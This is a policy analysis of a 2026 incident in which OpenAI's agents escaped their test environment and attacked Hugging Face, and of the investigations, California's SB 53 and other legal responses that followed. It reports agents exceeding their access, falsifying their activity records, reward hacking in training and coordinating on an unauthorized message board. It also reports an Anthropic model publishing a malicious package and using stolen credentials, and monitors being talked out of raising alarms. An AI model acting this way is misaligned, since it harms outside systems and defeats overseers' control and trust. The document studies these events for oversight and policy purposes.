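OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. The version of their report on the website of Redwood Research lists the seven questions they agreed with OpenAI on July 29:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally or intend to release them?
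2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What were their main actions, and in what order?
4. How did their reasoning develop?
5. Did they actively conceal what they were doing?
6. Did copies of the models work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the behavior?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in had spread, and how good OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were. OpenAI also limited the inquiry to June 26 through July 13, which left out the first message boards in May and the takeover of the research cluster, arguably the most alarming part of the episode.

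The investigators could not run the main research model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems, so they depended on the company for the data they requested.

The original plan was a single two-day visit. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, then received some 200 more. They did not get the full contents of the message board until late on the final day. In their first draft, they warned that they could not draw confident conclusions, and OpenAI invited them back.

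During the second visit, they took a sample of messages and tried to trace each one to the agent that had written it. Most of those agents were missing from the transcripts they had been given. OpenAI repeated the check and found that the transcripts covered only about 30 percent of the relevant activity. It then collected a much larger set for a third visit in mid-August. The final set of about 1,300 transcripts covered just over 90 percent of the activity on the message board during the main week.

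The investigators learned only on their third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own activity records, so their report would have missed this if OpenAI had held them to the original two days. They found falsification in at least 96 transcripts. Every case they identified was a small experiment, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to search it. OpenAI gave them roughly $400,000 worth of free credits for this, and they took no other payment. The model made mistakes that they sometimes caught only much later, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was examining. They did not catch it lying, but doubted that they would have noticed if it had.

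### Whether the inquiry was independent

The investigators called their work independent. In a stricter sense, an independent investigation is one that the company under investigation cannot limit, edit or end. OpenAI could do all three. It set the dates, the questions needed its approval, and it could redact any information that was not already public. The investigators could return only if OpenAI invited them.

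The arrangement still revealed more than OpenAI's own account did. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* notes that OpenAI's technical report contains almost none of the models' reasoning in their own words, although the blog post published with it quotes some. The outside report quotes much more. The blog post also describes agents that refused to join the attack. The investigators searched for agents that had tried to warn a human, and found between three and six that briefly considered it but did not do it.

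OpenAI was fairly open about its redactions. The investigators were free to describe the terms of their work, and they stated that, apart from the redactions marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. One marked restriction limited the public version to 30 verbatim excerpts of the models' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model was trained.

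The investigators themselves provide the strongest evidence against calling the inquiry independent. They explain in a footnote that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These concerns affected some of their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and the admission makes them easier to trust, but readers cannot tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and the investigators made changes in response.

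Government investigators were not conducting an equivalent inquiry. Two experts, Arnold and Llerena, wrote that no agency had both the legal mandate and the expertise to investigate. Common Dreams quotes them as saying that the only people to examine the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent." The National Transportation Safety Board, by contrast, did not need Uber's goodwill to investigate the crash in Tempe or the next one.

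The outside report is good evidence about what the agents did during one week in July but much weaker evidence about OpenAI, because the agreement ruled out most questions about the company's conduct.

### What METR thinks an investigation should answer

On July 28, the day before it agreed on the narrower investigation, METR set out what a full one would involve. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to establish what the models had done and what in their training had caused it. The August inquiry covered most of the models' actions but did not examine their causes in training.

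| METR's question | August inquiry |
|---|---|
| Which models were involved, and under what conditions? | Included |
| How did the agents' reasoning change during the incident? | Included |
| Did they deceive people or collude with one another? | Included |
| Was the incident part of a broader pattern? | Excluded |
| Would the agents have done something worse in other circumstances? | Excluded |
| How did training produce the behavior? | Excluded |
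| Would the company's planned fixes remove the cause? | Excluded |

Transcripts alone can't answer the excluded questions. Investigators would also have to run the models to see whether the behavior recurs in similar situations, and search the training data for earlier examples. The most thorough method is to train a model without part of the training data and check whether the behavior disappears. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that METR never presented the August inquiry as a substitute for one.

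OpenAI found that, in a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly cheated by probing the systems around them, and that the training rewarded this. It thinks the unauthorized messaging came from exercises that taught agents to work together. Both explanations are plausible, but so was the Therac-25 manufacturer's explanation of the Hamilton overdose, which was probably wrong. No outsider has published a test of either of OpenAI's explanations.

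Anthropic's more recent experience also shows that early explanations can be wrong. On July 30, it described its own incidents as closer to operational failures. It said that someone had left the test environment connected to the internet, and that the models had apparently believed everything they attacked was simulated. Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation. Further experiments suggested that the models had explained away evidence that the systems were real, and that they were too willing to risk harm to finish a task. Anthropic said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

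### OpenAI's voluntary changes

OpenAI locked away the research model and temporarily stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behavior, on the newest models it planned to release. On August 26, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, though some other research was slowly resuming.

Several other changes were meant to last. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during this kind of training or testing. For its more powerful Astra models, the requirement covers all tool use. Staff have 30 minutes to establish that a severe alert is false, and otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also isolating its test environments more strictly, writing clearer rules about who can stop a run, and training models to stop when a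 task is broken or impossible.

The 30-minute rule rightly puts the burden of proof on those who say the system is safe, as most regulators outside the United States did when they grounded the 737 MAX after its second crash.

No outside body requires OpenAI to keep any of these changes. The training pause was always temporary. Stricter isolation is built into OpenAI's systems, which is one way to pass the first test for a durable control, but the monitoring requirement and the 30-minute rule are company policies that bind employees only as long as management keeps them. OpenAI's announcement gives no outside body the power to check compliance with those policies or penalize a breach.

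It is also unclear how much protection the monitoring provides. In October, METR and Redwood each had an employee spend three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system, and METR reports that the two found several new weaknesses. Anthropic tested a new set of its own reasoning monitors on its three main incidents. The monitors would have missed the worst incident, because the model's repeated claims that it was in a simulation convinced the monitor too. A monitor that a model can persuade not to raise an alarm works less like an interlock than like the pilots whom Boeing and the FAA counted on to recognize a false MCAS activation.

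OpenAI was probably right to act before it had a full explanation. Cutting a test environment off from the internet helps whatever the cause, much like the trading pauses after the flash crash. Changes to training depend much more on identifying the cause correctly.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic's incidents were smaller than OpenAI's, and each run involved only one agent. In the most serious incident, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. It then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

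Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and at first reported three incidents. It found a fourth, from January 2026, while collecting transcripts for METR to examine. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Preparing for METR's investigation had therefore made the record more complete before the investigators began.

Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on September 9, allows considerably more time and access than OpenAI's. It runs for eight weeks instead of a few days, and METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Employees may share confidential information with METR. Both sides have to agree to any extension, although Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

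According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, Anthropic lifted a pause on its riskier cybersecurity tests before finishing its investigation, but added new controls, including a system to detect models trying to escape. In a simulated version of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two later models still did so about 30 percent of the time.

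Wider access for METR will not necessarily tell the public more. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked under terms that let Anthropic veto publication, though Anthropic redacted nothing. A separate METR project, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, had better terms because METR could disclose whether its findings depended on redacted information. The findings did depend on it, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers knew that evidence was missing but had to rely on METR's account of what it meant.

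If the eight weeks began with the announcement, they ended on November 4. METR's list of updates through November 5 includes no report on the incidents. But the list omits the Hugging Face report too, so the absence is only weak evidence that no report was published. The two sides may also have extended the inquiry.

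## Legal responses to the Hugging Face incident

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California already had a law requiring AI companies to tell the state about dangerous incidents, but the officials who administer it concluded that OpenAI did not have to report this one. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", meaning the level of harm or danger at which a company must report an incident. Knight Capital broke a rule that covered its failure, but the California law seems not to have covered OpenAI's, even though lawmakers wrote it with rogue AI models in mind.

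Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. The law defines these as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

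Developers must report every "critical safety incident". The text of the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A "catastrophic risk" materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
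4. A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

The first and third clauses are easy to apply. OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt.

The second clause depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. A single incident must contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of several things, such as evading its developer's control or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The agents did both, so the attack was the kind of conduct the legislature had worried about, but it caused far too little damage to meet the definition.

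The fourth clause, the only one that doesn't require anyone to have been harmed, is harder to dismiss. Arnold and Llerena (2026) considered each of the clause's conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, about a week after OpenAI admitted its role. They thought the attack might meet some but doubted that it met all.

The exception for evaluations probably did not protect OpenAI, because it covers evaluations designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking on set tasks. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the text of the law is narrower than that.

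In July, it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. Outside investigators reported 16 days after the hearing that some agents had falsified their activity records. This finding strengthens the argument for the fourth clause, although the known cases were only small experiments.

The hardest condition to meet is that the deception show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in AI models increase the harm they could do, and that an attack with limited damage falls far short of mass casualties. One could reply that hundreds of agents jointly attacked an outside company without instructions, which is stronger evidence of danger than a better score on a hacking test. The state was right about the first three clauses, but its answer on the fourth is debatable. Cal OES did not change its position after the investigators' report.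 In September its spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

The fourth clause is also somewhat circular, because a company has to know whether its model was deceptive, and how dangerous the deception was, before it can tell whether it must report. Often nobody will know until someone has investigated, and Arnold and Llerena argue that reports are supposed to help start investigations.

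### What a report would have told the state

Even if the law had applied, California would have learned very little. Developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on July 20, so its report would have been due by August 4, two weeks after the company told the public.

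The report need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. OpenAI's first public announcement contained more than this. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, and must produce an annual summary that does not identify the companies.

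Reporting could have been more useful in late May, when a team at OpenAI noticed the agents' message board and their unauthorized internet access. Nobody had been harmed, so this was a near miss at most. Under a 15-day deadline, the state would have received a report by mid-June, almost four weeks before the attack. Cal OES might not have known what to do with the report, but someone at OpenAI would have had to write it, and the leaders who resumed testing in July without knowing about the message board might then have learned of it.

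Other parts of SB 53 did apply to OpenAI. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers the risks of using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must regularly send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of those risks, and they must not make materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the attack. Whether OpenAI followed its own framework is a more promising legal question than whether it missed a reporting deadline.

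But enforcement of SB 53 was still unproven seven months after it took effect. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### Reporting rules in New York, Illinois and Europe

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in identical terms, so they have the same gap. They differ mainly in administration. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of 15 days, and sends the reports to an office in its financial regulator. Illinois puts its emergency management agency in charge, according to KPMG. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts all three laws as enacted. Copying a definition makes compliance easier for companies that operate nationwide, but here it also meant that three states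 shared a threshold that had never been tested in a real incident.

The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold for reporting. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). They must also track such incidents and report possible corrective measures. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a single death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025).

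The EU AI Act sets no billion-dollar minimum, but it is still unclear whether the July attack would qualify as a serious incident. The Act does not say how much harm to property is serious, and DLA Piper notes that businesses have complained about its vague terms. The European Commission's guidelines and its code of practice for developers both treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, neither document binds companies or courts, though the Commission intends to base its enforcement on its own reading of the Act.

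The Commission has also tried to make reporting less risky for companies by stating in the instructions for its reporting form that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This helps a little with the liability problem that McGregor thinks has stalled the sharing of incident data, but a company's lawyers may still worry about the facts in the report.

### What California has enacted and what it has proposed

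In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stronger bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 53. It would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. OpenAI's leaders opposed it, as did eight members of Congress, who called the concerns behind it "hypothetical". Governor Newsom vetoed it. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that the bill set strict standards based on model size without properly considering whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

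Wiener now says SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He may be right, but he wrote the bill, and nobody can know how the state would have enforced it. An audit might have found that OpenAI was not running its reasoning monitors on these tests. The audit would have helped only if the auditor had looked at internal testing and OpenAI had acted on the findings before July.

OpenAI began calling for stronger regulation after the attack. On August 22, it said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It had opposed this law too (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company had learned something alarming about its models, so the change may well have been sincere. It also had practical reasons to support regulation, since a company that expects new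 rules can gain from helping to write them, and a large company can afford compliance more easily than its smaller rivals.

Newsom signed two laws on auditing on September 9. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organizations that can check AI systems for safety. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and, from January 1, 2029, bars unregistered auditors from performing certain audits of compliance with state law. OpenAI supported both. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because they would create a separate California system while national and international standards were still developing. These solutions, too, had been prepared in advance. Lawmakers introduced both bills in early 2025, more than a year before the attack.

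Later that month Newsom issued an executive order telling state agencies to implement the two laws faster. In the order, he also asked a group of experts how to update the state's AI safety laws and how dangerous models could be shut down. The resulting recommendations came out on November 18. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) mixes existing laws with proposals in its summary, and a table makes the two easier to tell apart.

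| Measure | Status in late November 2026 | What it does or would do |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Law, in force since January 2026 | Requires safety frameworks and reports of critical safety incidents |
| SB 813 | Law, signed in September 2026 | Sets criteria for independent verification organizations |
| AB 1405 | Law, signed in September 2026, with the registry due by January 2029 | Limits certain audits to registered auditors |
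| September executive order | In effect, addressed to state agencies | Speeds up the auditing laws and asks experts for recommendations |
| November recommendations | Proposed | Would have the state set minimum safety standards, require independent testing throughout training and use, widen incident reporting, allow emergency shutdowns, and let the state limit AI that designs its own successors |

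The enacted laws mostly specify who may check AI companies. Requiring companies to undergo checks and changing the reporting threshold are still only proposals. The November recommendations also revive much of what Newsom vetoed two years earlier, including outside checks and a way to shut models down. Kingdon's theory would predict this, because the ideas were ready when the attack made them politically attractive.

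From January 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine which companies the law covers. The annual review does not include the definition of "critical safety incident", where the July attack exposed the problem, so the legislature will have to take up that definition on its own initiative.

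Xavier Becerra, who replaces Gavin Newsom as governor of California in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, urged Newsom to call a special session or use existing powers instead of waiting. The article draws on Newsom's press releases, which collected praise from supporters, so it gives little idea of how strong the opposition will be.

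### The AI Kill Switch Act and other federal bills

Congress responded within days of OpenAI's announcement, but mostly with bills and requests. Members demanded key records from OpenAI and had obtained little as of early September. On July 23, two members of the House, the California Democrat Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow down, suspend or completely shut down a model (Stan, 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*). The secretary of homeland security could order them to do so if a system was judged capable of "catastrophic harm", but would first have to consult the director of national intelligence and the commerce secretary. Companies would also have to preserve technical evidence and report incidents.

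A shutdown order in July would have come too late, because Hugging Face had ended the intrusion itself before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. The government can't order a company to stop an attack the company hasn't noticed. The stock market's circuit breakers avoid this problem by halting trading automatically when prices cross a set threshold. A shutdown order relies on people to detect the danger, identify the model and agree that the harm could be catastrophic. Such an order would be more useful in a slower emergency, or when a company knew about a danger and refused to stop. The bill's rules on reporting and preserving evidence might have made more difference in the Hugging Face case than its shutdown power.

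Another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, was already under discussion. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing models during tests and pressed for a committee to take up the bill in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The amendment would have addressed one of the known weaknesses that let the agents out.

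When California published its recommendations in November, the governor's office still described the federal approach as mainly voluntary. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government had also actively opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier AI, out of concern that rules would slow development. A state law can therefore face a federal threat even if it keeps its support within the state. If the federal government instead adopts a reporting rule at least as strict as SB 53's, Cal OES can let companies follow that rule.

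On September 4, Wiener and state legislators Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois called on the leading AI companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes them describing the agents' behavior as a "warning shot", meaning an incident that does limited harm but reveals a danger of much greater harm. Wiener and Bores had written their states' AI safety laws, and they were now asking the companies to act voluntarily on a danger those laws did not clearly cover.

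### The Cyber Safety Review Board and its proposed successor

In November, members of both parties proposed a federal board to review cybersecurity and AI incidents. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) places the bill amid a series of technology outages, so its supporters were concerned with more than the Hugging Face incident. The board could answer the questions that OpenAI kept out of the August inquiry only if it could obtain evidence without the company's consent.

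The United States had recently had a board of this kind, the Cyber Safety Review Board. President Joe Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and it began work in the Department of Homeland Security the following year. It was loosely modeled on the NTSB and brought together government officials and private experts to study major breaches. Its best-known report, in 2024, concluded that Microsoft could have prevented an intrusion in which hackers linked to China read US officials' email.

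Unlike the NTSB, the board could not compel companies to hand over evidence, and it was created by executive order rather than by law. In January 2025, the new administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including the board. This ended both the board and its inquiry into Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. A board established by Congress would have been harder to abolish.

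### Seven choices in designing a reporting system

Other industries have had decades to work out how to report incidents. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim drew seven design dimensions from earlier research, then examined nine cases from safety-critical industries. Applying these dimensions to SB 53 shows that it has limitations besides its threshold.

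| Dimension | SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Alert the government to emerging dangers and help it respond |
| Who reports, and to whom | Developers must report to Cal OES, and members of the public may |
| Type of incident | Stolen or altered weights, catastrophic harm, loss of control, and deception of the developer |
| How far the danger has to materialize | Actual harm for three of the four kinds |
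| Enforcement | Mandatory for frontier models, with civil penalties for large developers |
| Anonymity | The state knows who reported, but its annual summary does not identify companies |
| What happens after a report | Cal OES must review it and may pass it on |

The legislature wanted to know about dangers as they emerged, but three of the four kinds of incident are reportable only after someone has been hurt or the damage has become enormous. The government would probably hear about most of those anyway. Early warning therefore depends almost entirely on the clause about deception, which is the hardest to interpret.

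The last row is weak as well. The reporting provisions require Cal OES to read reports and summarize them once a year, but don't require anyone to investigate an incident, warn other developers or check that the company has fixed the cause. In aviation, the NTSB does much of this. Arnold and Llerena recommend giving agencies the power to investigate, because officials often won't know which details they need until after a serious incident.

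### Whether wider reporting would produce useful information

Requiring more reports could produce reports that nobody reads. This more or less happened at the FDA in the 1990s, when the agency could not keep up with reports of device malfunctions. A company that fears penalties may also report everything in cautious, uninformative language. SB 53's form asks only for a short statement, which would make that easy.

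The number of AI incidents like the one in July still looks manageable. The governor's office refers to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped a test environment and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. Anthropic found only four serious incidents in its own transcripts. Even a small office could read a few dozen reports a year. It could not keep up if developers had to report every instance of a model cheating, since METR has found that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tests.

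The objection is therefore stronger against a vague duty than a broad one. A rule requiring a report whenever a model gains unauthorized access to someone else's computers would have covered the Hugging Face incident, similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta, and one in May in which OpenAI's agents reportedly hijacked a German website. Nobody would have had to prove deception or estimate the risk of a catastrophe. But such a specific rule would miss the next kind of failure, so Arnold and Llerena want regulators to be able to revise the list. They also suggest that companies could send a brief notice during an emergency and a full account afterwards, so that writing the report doesn't interfere with stopping the incident.

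A harder problem is that stricter reporting rules could discourage monitoring. SB 53's deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its models carefully will have more to report than one that doesn't. Arnold and Llerena see a similar risk in tying reports to safety assessments without setting a minimum standard for those assessments. Wider reporting requirements would probably have to come with a duty to monitor.

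Someone in government also has to understand the incident reports. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) treats SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. It says that early choices, including how to sort incident information, will shape how California manages AI risks for years, and that the state needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Several contributors have since moved, one to Cal OES and others to Anthropic and OpenAI, so the paper comes from people close to both the state government and the companies the law covers.

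The California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists January 1, 2027, as the due date for the first annual summary of critical safety incidents. Under the state's reading of the law, the summary does not have to include the Hugging Face attack.

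## Which features went with durable controls

By December 2026, legislators had responded to the attack on Hugging Face mostly with proposals, and it was unclear which would last. Responses to older failures give some idea of what to look for. The table scores eleven of them against the five tests for a durable control and leaves the 2026 response undecided.

| Response | Binding or built in | Outlived the attention | Enforced | Revised after misfiring | Worked in a later emergency |
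|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's redesigned booster joint | Built in | Yes | Built in | No known misfire | No joint accident in the next 87 missions |
| NASA's safety office | Weakly | In name | No | No | No |
| Therac-25 hardware interlocks | Built in | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Unknown, but no recorded overdoses since |
| US hospitals' duty to report device injuries | Yes | Yes | Weakly for years | Unclear | No early warning by 1997 |
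| Trading pauses for US shares | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly in 2015, yes in 2020 |
| Market access rule for brokers | Yes | Yes | Yes, sometimes with small fines | Partly, through guidance | Not at Knight; later successes are hard to see |
| FAA's directive to MAX pilots, 2018 | Yes | No | Unclear | No | No |
| MCAS redesign and 2020 certification law | Yes | So far | Mostly | Yes, with a partial retreat | Not yet tested |
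| Federal crash reports for automated cars | Yes | Yes, in a reduced form | Yes | Yes | Partly, at Cruise |
| Court penalties for invented citations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with harsher penalties | No |
| Detroit's limits on facial recognition arrests | Yes | Too early | A court can, until 2028 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Responses to the Hugging Face attack | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

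Some of these scores are debatable, especially in the last column, because few of the controls have faced a clear emergency. Only the trading pauses come close to passing all five tests, and they worked badly in August 2015, before the exchanges fixed them. The penalties for invented citations pass four tests but fail the one that matters most to clients, because lawyers still cite cases that don't exist even though judges keep imposing the penalties.

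Eleven cases are too few to establish what caused the differences. At least eight features could plausibly explain them, and eight yes-or-no features can combine in 256 ways. A case can still count against an explanation if a control lasted without the supposed cause or failed despite it.

### Two near-matched pairs

The most useful comparisons are between failures that had a lot in common but drew different responses.

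| Pair | What was the same | What was different |
|---|---|---|
| First and second MAX crashes | Aircraft, software, manufacturer, regulator, similar death tolls | The second came after a warning to pilots and resembled the first, and other countries grounded the aircraft |
| Stock market in 2010, Treasury market in 2014 | A violent price swing that reversed within the hour, no agreed cause, the SEC and CFTC among the investigators | In 2010 one regulator could ask for a common rule, ordinary investors had lost money, and exchanges already had circuit breakers |

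The MAX crashes are the closer match. The FAA grounded the aircraft only after the second crash, which removed its reason for waiting. After the Lion Air crash, officials could believe that crews would cope once reminded of the right checklist. The Ethiopian crew took off four months after that reminder, and their plane still crashed. The death toll can't explain why the FAA acted only the second time, because the first crash killed more people. Neither can the FAA's legal powers, which were the same both times, or Boeing's promise of new software, which it had already made by the end of November 2018.

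Even this pair of crashes is consistent with several explanations. Foreign regulators had grounded most of the fleet before the FAA acted, so outside pressure changed at the same time as the evidence. Democrats had also taken control of the House in January 2019, and their staff on its transportation committee wrote the fullest account of what went wrong. Everyone who judged the second crash already knew about the first, so the two cases were not independent.

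The stock and Treasury markets are less closely matched. The comparison is evidence against the idea that regulators need to understand a failure before they can act, because they acted after the 2010 flash crash and researchers still disagree about what caused it. But a capable authority, visible losses and a ready-made remedy were all present in 2010 and all missing in 2014, so nobody can tell from this pair which of them mattered. Treasury trading was also less centralized, which would have made it hard for even a single regulator to halt trading across all venues.

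### Deaths, losses and publicity

Reform and regulatory action did not depend only on how many people died. Congress rewrote the certification law after the two MAX crashes killed 346 people, but the control with the best record in the table followed a failure that hurt nobody. The FAA left the MAX flying after the first crash killed 189 people, yet it grounded the MAX-9 the day after a door plug failure that killed nobody.

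Publicity went with durable controls somewhat more closely than the number of victims did. Millions of people could see the flash crash, while the Therac-25 injured patients one at a time, in hospitals that mostly did not hear about one another's accidents. But publicity was not enough in the courts, where the same mistake became more common in the record even after newspapers around the world reported the fine in *Mata v. Avianca*.

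*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) tested the link between harm and reform across 85 countries. Governments had rated their own progress on 22 goals for reducing disaster risk from 1 to 5. The researchers compared each country's average scores for 2007–2011 with its scores for 2011–2015. They also counted the country's floods, storms, earthquakes and other disasters in the earlier period, along with the deaths, people affected and economic losses. They divided each of these figures by the country's long-term average, so a value above 1 was higher than usual for that country.

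Countries that suffered unusually heavy harm from disasters did not tend to reform more. The correlations were very weak and slightly negative for every measure of harm. Adjusting for income, starting scores and the type of disaster did not change the general result. Japan's economic losses, which included the 2011 tsunami and the Fukushima nuclear accident, were 3.4 times its 30-year average, but its policy score did not change. Chile's losses were about 5.5 times its average, and it reported the second-largest improvement of any country in the study.

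The measure is blunt. Governments graded themselves, and the score is an average over 22 goals, so raising a single goal by two points adds only about 0.09. The timing can also hide quick reforms, because a government that responded at once to a disaster in 2008 may already have raised its score in the first period, leaving less improvement to find in the second. Still, if death and damage were a strong cause of reform, some sign of it should appear in data from 85 countries. Nohrstedt and colleagues conclude that researchers have to look at the politics that follow a disaster to explain why some countries change and others don't.

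### Reproducible faults and ready remedies

AECL spent almost a year telling hospitals that the Therac-25 could not have burned their patients. That claim became much harder to defend once Fritz Hager, the physicist in Tyler, could reliably reproduce the fault. When anyone can reproduce a fault, it is difficult for the manufacturer to offer another explanation.

A failure does not have to be reproducible to lead to durable controls. Nobody could rerun the flash crash of May 6, 2010, but the SEC approved the first trading pauses 35 days later. Understanding an error is not always enough to stop it, either. Lawyers and judges know how invented citations arise, yet they continue to appear. Whether reproducing a fault matters seems to depend on the remedy. AECL had to find the mistake in its software to correct it, but a trading pause or a limit on a broker's orders acts on the symptom, whatever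 the cause.

Exchanges could also introduce a pause quickly because they already had circuit breakers. The same pattern appears outside finance. Swenja Surminski and co-authors studied whether Hurricane Sandy in 2012 had changed New York City's plans for adapting to climate change. They found that action after such an event may depend heavily on earlier planning and on the organization's capacity. An emergency leaves officials little time to weigh new options, so they use the plans they have.

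But available remedies can go unused through several failures. AECL took 17 months to announce the separate turntable sensor that a consultant had recommended for the Therac-25, and three more patients received fatal overdoses in that time. Boeing had built most of the missing MCAS safeguards into a military tanker before either MAX crashed. The SEC had a complete proposal to extend its technology rules to large brokers but withdrew it in 2025. A ready remedy therefore seems almost necessary for a fast response, but it is far from sufficient.

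Hindsight probably also exaggerates the importance of having a proposal ready. In any technical field, someone has usually already proposed a change, so after a reform it is easy to find a memo that anticipated it. A fair test would also count the proposals that were ready when a disaster happened but were not adopted.

### Who had the power to act, and who investigated

Durable controls were fairly consistently missing where nobody had enough authority to impose them. Detroit's settlement left every other police department free to keep making arrests as before, and the judges who fined lawyers had no power over the chatbots. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, by contrast, could suspend Cruise's whole driverless fleet.

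Organizations with the authority to act do not always use it. The FAA could have grounded every MAX in the United States in November 2018 and chose not to. Citigroup's London desk still had no hard limit on the value of a basket after years of warnings from a British regulator. In these cases, lacking authority predicts failure better than having it predicts success.

Independent investigations were less closely linked to durable controls than one might expect. Nobody officially investigated the Therac-25 accidents, but the interlocks lasted. The first trading pauses were in place before the final report on the flash crash. After the Uber crash in Tempe, the National Transportation Safety Board produced a far better account than most AI failures get, but the regulator it addressed left safety assessments voluntary.

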